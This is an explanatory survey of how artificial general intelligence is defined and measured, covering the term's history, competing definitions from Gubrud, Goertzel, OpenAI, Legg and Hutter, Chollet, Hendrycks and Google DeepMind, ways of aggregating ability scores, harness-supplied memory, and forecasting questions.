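# Artificial general intelligence as a threshold: how it is defined and what its expected arrival means for governance

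## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and why are there so many definitions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, as opposed to physical ones. Several companies are trying to build it, and forecasters, investors and governments often treat its arrival as the start of a new era, but they disagree about what would count as AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close with its new model, Astra. Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AI met some older definitions several years ago. Other definitions require essential faculties that today's systems still lack.

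AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, meaning a system that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. It played chess better than almost anyone alive but could not play draughts or write a letter. A large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a passage of text, is general in a way that Deep Blue was not, because people can give it tasks for which nobody specifically trained it. Generality and skill are separate dimensions. Musser describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first language models as general but barely articulate. Most uses of the term AGI require a good deal of both. Real systems are harder to classify because their abilities are jagged, meaning that they excel at some hard tasks and fail at some easy ones.

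Testing a claim that a system has reached human level requires a way to measure it, commonly a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score means little without a human baseline, which is how well a stated group of people does on the same tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. They also want the tasks kept private, because a correct answer is weak evidence of ability if it was in the system's training data. Even with private tasks, a score can mislead. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*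 that a machine with a good mark on a human exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same mark could do.

An operational definition includes a test for whether a system meets it. "As intelligent as a person" is not operational. Under the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AGI has arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Anyone could judge the result, but an engineer might build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and does nothing else, so the test is a poor guide to generality. Most definitions of AGI come close to what people mean by the term but include no test.

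### Where the term came from

Researchers hoped to build machines with general intelligence before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". By the 1990s, after repeated disappointments, much of the field had turned to narrower problems.

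The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which argued that a military production system that runs without people would destabilise any confrontation between rough equals, since each side would fear being late to rearm. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

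Gubrud reasoned that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast processors, and would not need twenty years of schooling for each new copy. He expected real systems to take unexpected forms and to bypass human equivalence. When Burnell and colleagues quoted his definition in 2026, they left out the words "industrial or military", which makes it read like a statement about cognition in general.

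The phrase spread after it was coined again a few years later. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on systems of broad, human-level ability, and needed a title. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he recalls that "Real AI" seemed too edgy, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2026 paper, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (DeepMind dates this to 2001, Goertzel to "2002 or so".) Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel explains why the editors rejected "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. It implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds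 really have them.

Unlike Gubrud's definition, the book's own, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, makes no comparison with humans. It covers systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". For this group AGI was a research programme, and the name was partly a rebuke to colleagues working on chess. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the name amounted to "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those who did meaningful work and those who did not, though many of the narrow projects later helped the field advance.

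Goertzel concedes that the name has problems, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She argues that cognitive abilities trade off against each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. If she is right, a single scale with "human level" marked on it does not correspond to anything. Her objection applies less to definitions based on how many listed tasks a system can do, because they don't require a single underlying quantity.

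The best-known definition of that kind comes from the Charter that the company OpenAI published in April 2018. The Charter commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" is stricter than "match", "economically valuable" leaves out whatever nobody pays for, and "work" covers more than desk work. "Humans" could mean average people or the best in each trade, and "most" could be a share of tasks, of jobs or of wages. The definition is not operational, because the Charter contains no test for whether a system meets it.

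OpenAI itself has not kept to one wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both work and autonomy. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), still gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but he does not define the term. The abbreviation appears twelve times in the Charter and twice in his text, which also uses "superintelligence" and "truly general AI".

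### The choices inside a definition

A definition of AGI may settle or leave open a handful of choices, and a hypothetical system called Clerk helps show how much depends on each. In tests, Clerk does nine in ten of the tasks that people do at a computer at least as well as the median worker in the relevant occupation. It beats the leading specialists in only a few fields. It has no robot body and keeps no memory between assignments. A person has to correct it about once a day. A few firms have bought it, and a finished task costs twice what the worker would have charged.

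If AGI is defined as AI that performs as well in tests as the median worker on most tasks done at a computer, then Clerk is AGI. Each change below alters one part of that definition and leaves Clerk the same.

Definitions of AGI differ in whom they compare the system with. Clerk fails if the standard is the best expert in each field instead of the median worker. A lower standard is the median adult, who has never read an X-ray or closed a company's accounts, so a system that beats the median adult at those jobs may still be useless to a hospital or an accounting firm. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. At the top of any such scale, the meaning of AGI shifts, because a system that equalled the best specialist in every field would do something no single person has ever done.

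*Which tasks count, and do they include physical work?* Clerk meets a definition that requires "most" computer tasks, but not one that requires "all" of them. If physical work counts too, it may not meet even the "most" standard. Suppose that computer work makes up half of all paid work by value, and that Clerk's successes are spread evenly across it. Then Clerk covers 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of the total, and on a literal reading of the OpenAI Charter it is not AGI. Many later definitions avoid this result by leaving out physical work, which in itself brings AGI closer. Mitchell links the change to Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. She told Scientific American that robots went on struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

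*Ability or effect?* Some definitions are based on a system's effect on the economy rather than its abilities. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions two: $100 billion in profits, and growth in world output of 10 per cent a year. Clerk fails both because hardly anyone uses it. Effects are easier to verify than abilities, but they are only loosely related to generality. A narrow product could earn $100 billion, while a general system could earn nothing because its owner kept it in the laboratory or a regulator banned it.

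*Does it learn on the job?* An employee who forgot everything each evening would soon lose the job, however brilliant. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book requires the ability to learn new problems after creation. On a strict reading, that learning must last, and Clerk does not meet the requirement. A definition based on performance in a single sitting would not test for lasting learning.

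*With how much autonomy?* A person has to step in once a day to get Clerk back on course. That may be tolerable in an assistant, but it is hard to reconcile with "highly autonomous", and harder still with METR's usage, in which AGI automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including complex projects that last months. Whether Clerk qualifies also depends on what counts as part of the system. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and a better one might keep Clerk on course for weeks with no change to the model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

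*At what cost?* If AGI has to be cheaper than the worker it replaces, Clerk fails today but could pass next year with the same abilities if the price of computing fell. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. That standard would disqualify Clerk because of how it acquired its skills, regardless of the price of using them.

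Real definitions fill in some of these choices and leave others blank.

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Physical work | Learning | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Control of machinery such as aircraft and factories | Acquires general knowledge | Implied: replaces the person |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Nobody | A variety of complex problems | Not stated | Required | Required |
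| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | Not stated | High |
| METR | Experts | The vast majority of non-physical work | Excluded | Not stated | Implied: projects of months |

None of the four mentions cost. So two people can accept the Charter's definition, look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI, without either making a mistake.

### Neighbouring terms

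Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, and Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says in the same article that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or something else, such as consciousness. The confusion matters in practice because a system could qualify as AGI by matching ordinary office workers while being far from able to outthink every human institution.

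Transformative AI is defined by its effects. METR describes it as AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. It does not have to resemble a human mind, and a collection of narrow systems might be enough. AGI that was too expensive to run, however, would transform very little. The term suits people who study growth, employment or political power, because they want to know how large the change is. Its weakness is that much of the change will already have happened by the time anyone can measure it.

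The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which ask AI researchers when they expect various advances. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasters need wording this specific so that respondents answer the same question. The bar is much higher than the Charter's because it covers every task instead of most and includes cost, so a predicted date for HLMI shouldn't be read as a date for AGI in most other senses.

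Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about AI's benefits, it marks a threshold from which he counts forward five to ten years. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay about the risks, to be precise about what level of AI was under discussion. The definition begins with a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. A short commentary, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, summarises the rest as acting autonomously over long periods, using digital tools, coordinating many copies and working much faster than people. The commentary also objects that the list omits robust generalisation, abstraction and models of the world. Amodei sets a much higher bar for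 intellectual work than the Charter does, but powerful AI need not do most paid work, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, found 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. It attributes much of the variety to the different purposes the definitions serve. People who build AI want a definition that describes a research goal, people who study its effects want one that identifies what changes society, and regulators want one that a law can use. Gubrud was studying war, Legg and Goertzel were naming a field, and the Charter stated a company's mission, which helps explain why their definitions differ. For regulation, the review favours terms based on impact or on specific capabilities. The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "general-purpose AI model", a legal category that does not require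 human-level ability.

Writing "AGI" into a statute carries a further risk. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. If the public comes to understand "AGI" to mean superintelligence, a law that uses the term without defining it could end up with a much higher threshold than its drafters intended.

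## Which capacities would a system need in order to count as general?

The hypothetical Clerk does most computer work as well as the median worker but forgets each assignment when it ends. Whether this disqualifies it as AGI depends on which capacities generality requires. Some researchers have answered with a formula that applies to any agent, human or machine, without naming particular abilities. Others test machines for each of the abilities that psychologists measure in people.

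### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, later surveyed some 70 definitions of intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then formalized this definition mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007).

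In their model an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment might be a game of chess or a bet on how two coins will land. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions pay. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

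- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- E is the set of all such environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including random behaviour with computable odds.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment (its Kolmogorov complexity), meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
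- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much as one that takes 10.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments because an infinite number of them cannot all count equally, and because they want to reward a preference for simple explanations. Most people, for example, continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers but gives 58 as the next, an answer that would be counted wrong on an intelligence test.

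Deep Blue does badly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation. This ranking matches the intuition that Deep Blue is narrow. It also shows how much of the total score comes from very simple environments, which *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) lists among the measure's problems. Nobody knows how a person would score, so the scale has no known human level, which most definitions of AGI need. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling human senses.

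An agent's score is also impossible to compute. Establishing K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes μ, but some of the shorter programs run for ever. No general method can tell a program that will never stop from one that is merely slow (this is the halting problem), so the search may never end. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original definition as unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs, using them as test environments and weighting each result by the program's length. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes replacing the weights with the "Speed Prior", which favours environments that a computer can calculate quickly over those with the shortest descriptions.

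An approximation would still depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If translating between two languages takes a 20-bit program, switching between them can change the weight of an environment by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that the choice of language may change how two agents rank, although they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple languages.

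### Learning a lot from a little

Legg and Hutter leave the use of computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, centered his definition on a different kind of efficiency, which is how much information a system needs to become skilled.

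In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can produce skill at a task without producing generality, if they have enough data. He describes a program that stores a vast table of situations, each paired with a good action, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest one in the table. With enough data, it could master any video game, yet it would have almost no ability to cope with anything unlike its table. OpenAI Five, which played a version of the video game Dota 2 restricted to 16 of its more than 100 characters, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

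Skill misleads here because of how people acquire it. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some broader ability to learn the game. A machine may have reached the same strength through its designers' knowledge or through sheer volume of practice. Chollet therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. His measure, slightly simplified in notation, is

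intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ].

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses that end in success, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower. P, for priors, is the share of the solution the system already contained before practice. E, for experience, is the relevant new information it received during practice. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing given both the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice material.

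Suppose two systems reach the same skill level on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both began with priors of 0.1. Chollet's measure divides the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. The first system needed experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second needed repeated exposure to the same lessons, which brought its experience to 1.1, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The faster learner therefore scores three times higher on this task.

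Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what "general" can mean. They see it as a strength that their measure does not depend on human beings. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, since a fit person can run, swim and climb but would still die at once on Venus. In his view, human intelligence is general only over the problems that people meet, so a test of AGI should stay within that range. It should also assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. He built a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on those assumptions, and its successor ARC-AGI-3 is part of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived. The puzzles stand in for his formula, which uses shortest-program lengths and so, like universal intelligence, cannot be computed.

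*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A system that arrived already able to do every office job would score poorly by Chollet's definition, because it had little left to learn. An employer or a labour ministry would still treat it as general. Chollet grants that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal, though his definition is a better guide to what happens when the work changes in ways the developer did not foresee.

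### Ten abilities from human testing

Unlike either formula, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists arrived at the theory by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which scores rise and fall together. The checklist has ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points is AGI.

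| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
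| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recording; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

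Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, their weakest ability. GPT-5 also gets none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (made-up claims stated with confidence) and none of the 2 for visual reasoning. Its 3 points for speed come from reading, writing and simple arithmetic. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models on the project's website, so the totals don't directly measure Astra or the other systems that people claimed were AGI that year.

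Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher bar than the words "well-educated adult" suggest. They explain that 100 points describes someone who has mastered every tested area, which a university degree does not guarantee. The score does not cover physical skills or specialist professional knowledge, so a system could reach 100 points and still not know enough to do a tax lawyer's job.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately built their battery from tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone may grade a system on these tasks with the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to game than a published benchmark and keeps it usable after any one set of questions is outdated. However, they acknowledge that two graders can reach different totals for the same model. A difference of a few points between models would mean little unless the same people had tested both.

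Contamination is a related problem, since companies sometimes train on material close to the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones. That should catch a system that has memorised answers, but it protects less well against a developer who generates a million practice questions of the same type. Chollet noticed this weakness in video-game tests that used unseen levels. Developers had the program that generated the levels, so they could produce as much training material as they wanted.

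Chollet also objects to using human abilities as the template. Psychologists still argue about how to divide up mental abilities, and he thinks their lists should inspire tests for machines without dictating them. He would also leave out "crystallised" abilities, which people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, general knowledge and most of mathematics. GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 points in those three areas and 28 out of 70 in the other seven, so about half its total comes from abilities that Chollet would not count. Its score in the other seven is still a large gain over GPT-4, which earned only 9 of those 70 points.

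People who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, so a short vocabulary test reveals something about a person's reasoning. This pattern may not hold for machines. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, which would suggest a serious impairment in a person. Testers can still use the list of human abilities for machines, because AGI is defined by comparison with people. But they can't infer one of a machine's abilities from another, so they need several separate tests for each.

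### How should uneven scores add up?

Suppose one system scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 81 per cent on all ten. Both average 81 per cent, since (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 81 per cent for the even system but 0 for the uneven one, because a single zero makes the product zero.

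Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average but warn against trusting it alone. They write that a system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the full profile beside the total. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the average is the wrong summary because a high score in one area can offset a zero in another. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean does. His measure averages the results for p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 per cent (the published total for GPT-5 is 57, one point below his starting figure).

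The direction of the change is convincing, but the numbers depend heavily on how zero scores are treated. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, and reports a mean of 16 per cent. Replacing them with 1 per cent would have given about 39 per cent. To support his measure, Fourati notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a mean of ten abilities are different quantities and need not agree.

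Strict means are also sensitive to how the list is divided. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that CHC theory treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two. If they had kept it whole, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 on it, or 20 per cent, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine abilities would have been about 54 per cent instead of 0.

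Changing the weights does not solve the problem either, because a system that lacks an ability can still score points on the others unless that ability carries all the weight. Reynolds objects to equal weights because some abilities support many others. A slow system can still learn, for example, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He proposes weights based mainly on how strongly each ability goes with general intelligence in people. His illustrative set gives 14 per cent to reasoning, 6 to speed and 7 each to memory storage and retrieval. Applying these weights to the published scores raises GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64 per cent. Reynolds regards memory storage as part of what intelligence is, yet the model now loses only 7 points for lacking it, instead of 10.

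The right way to aggregate ability scores depends on whether the definition of AGI requires "most" or "all" cognitive tasks. If it requires all of them, lacking a single ability that some task needs rules a system out, so the right summary is the system's lowest score, or a minimum standard for every ability. If "most" is enough, the relevant figure is the share of tasks that fail when the ability is absent, which none of the means measures. Poor rhythm would cause failure in few jobs, while the inability to retain anything would cause failure in nearly every job that lasts longer than a day. An average is still useful for tracking progress from one model to the next, but as a test of generality it gives the wrong answer in the case that matters, when a strong system lacks a necessary ability.

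### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, by Burnell and colleagues, divides cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite ones. It does not add scores across the faculties into a single total.

- The basic faculties are perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses.
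- The composite faculties are problem solving and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately, whereas it makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks battery. They also list attention, metacognition and social cognition as distinct capacities, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities.

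A system first performs a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be kept private, vary in format, and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. A human baseline group of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks. For each faculty, the evaluators report the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms, with a margin of uncertainty. They need the margin because a test may not measure the faculty it is meant to measure, and because the same model can give very different answers to the same question on different runs.

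According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on one or more faculties would probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each. They want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no sample captures the full range of human ability. They profile only hypothetical systems and don't assess any real one. They also find that good tests are scarce, with large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the better existing benchmarks are public.

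Most people would not meet a standard that required above-median ability in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. They are correlated in people, so the real share is larger, but it must still be well below half. A system at the median in every faculty would therefore have a more even range of abilities than the typical person.

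Percentiles can also hide how well a system does a task. When nearly everyone does a task almost perfectly, such as naming household objects, a few mistakes would put a system near the bottom of the sample. A system could also beat 80 per cent of people at a task most of them do badly and still be useless. Burnell and colleagues therefore want tests of complete workflows before anyone deploys a system, and they say researchers have yet to establish how much each faculty matters in practice.

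### Can a harness supply memory?

A model with no lasting memory can run inside software that keeps notes for it. Before each conversation, the software adds the relevant notes to the text the model reads, so the model can name a person it talked to the day before. Many current systems would meet a requirement for lasting memory only if such notes count as memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions", in which one strength covers for a missing ability. For example, developers often paste everything relevant into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. This is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They also say that search tools help a model avoid inventing facts but do not give it a memory of its own experience.

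Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its tools and judge it by what it achieves, whatever the mechanism. They recognise that allowing tools can defeat the purpose of a test. For example, a system that looks up a historical date on the internet demonstrates search rather than memory. They also hold that a robust system should keep learning after training and retain what it learns.

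Reynolds would ask whether a support extends an ability or substitutes for a missing one, and he would find out partly by removing the support. He proposes teaching a system new items, waiting, and checking what it retains in later sessions without outside help. But by excluding outside help, he already assumes an answer. If a notes file comes with the product, removing it tests a system that nobody uses. The remedy that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for the missing memory, a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, could itself be an add-on. So where the memory is stored cannot fully determine whether a support extends an ability or substitutes for one.

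A better dividing line is whether experience improves a system's skills as well as adding to its stored facts. A person with severe amnesia and a good notebook could look up a client's address, but might prepare the hundredth set of accounts with no more skill than the first. Notes can also preserve some skills if they record which methods worked, but the system then has to apply those lessons and discard outdated advice. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in how current systems learn from experience. It finds that their memory remains largely external to the model, and that models often fail to revise related beliefs consistently when new information arrives. The paper surveys other people's studies and tests no systems itself, so it cannot show how the best harnesses of 2026 perform.

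An experiment could therefore settle part of the dispute. An evaluator could give a complete system, including its notes, a hundred related assignments over several weeks, without anyone adjusting it in between, and give the same assignments to people who are new to the work. If the system improved as much as they did and kept the improvement after a break, the lack of memory inside the model would be a poor reason to deny that the system is general. If it could recite every earlier assignment but still repeated its early mistakes, the harness would have given it a record of its experience, but the system would not have learned from it.

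## How good at human work must a system be, and how does the answer move the forecasts?

Many definitions of AGI compare a system's work with human work and ignore how the system learns or remembers, because a system could improve with practice and still do worse than a new recruit. Forecasters estimate when systems will meet these standards, and their latest median dates range from 2028 to 2098.

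### Levels instead of a finishing line

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, examined nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. The rows grade how well a system performs tasks compared with people. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

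| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
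| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Not yet achieved (superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that prepares tax returns is compared with people who can prepare them. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may rank higher on some. Clerk, the hypothetical office system that matches the median worker on nine computer tasks in ten, performs at the Competent level. It might still not qualify as Competent AGI, because it forgets what it learns.

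Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions. They place the OpenAI Charter's definition two rows higher, at Exceptional. Some people were already calling the chatbots of 2023 AGI because of their breadth, a claim that corresponds to Emerging AGI in the grid. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about the system but have different rows in mind.

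The latest version of the paper, from September 2025, still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", but Morris and colleagues did not update their ratings from September 2023. They rated the chatbots of that time as competent at short essays and simple code, but only emerging at most other things, such as mathematics and getting facts right. GPT-5 has since earned full marks in mathematics on the Hendrycks battery, so part of the reason for the low rating no longer applies. The paper's ratings therefore don't show whether the systems of 2026 have reached Competent AGI.

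That would be hard to do, because the grid comes without a test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. The grid requires "most", but they expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage, though probably below 100. Clerk's 90 per cent could be above or below that mark. Showing that a system has *not* reached a level is easier, since a critic only has to find ordinary tasks that it cannot do. Burnell and colleagues present their ten faculties as a step towards the missing measurement.

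A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI (level 0) through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A more capable system makes the higher levels possible, but its owner can still choose a lower one. Morris and colleagues expect Competent AGI to suit collaboration, and full autonomy to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. The Charter combines capability and autonomy in one definition, which requires "highly autonomous systems", so a company could keep a system from qualifying by having a person approve each step.

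### Five questions and their dates

Forecasters need a threshold that someone can check on a given day. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has two questions about AGI. The one with the lower threshold, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, concerns a "weakly general" system. A single program must pass a Turing test (a judge who converses with it takes it for a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. A confident, credible statement by the developer can settle the question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote.

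Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, set a harder version in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges may send images and audio and try to expose the machine. The system must also answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so requiring the model car could delay the date until long after AI can do most remote jobs. The list also doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do those jobs.

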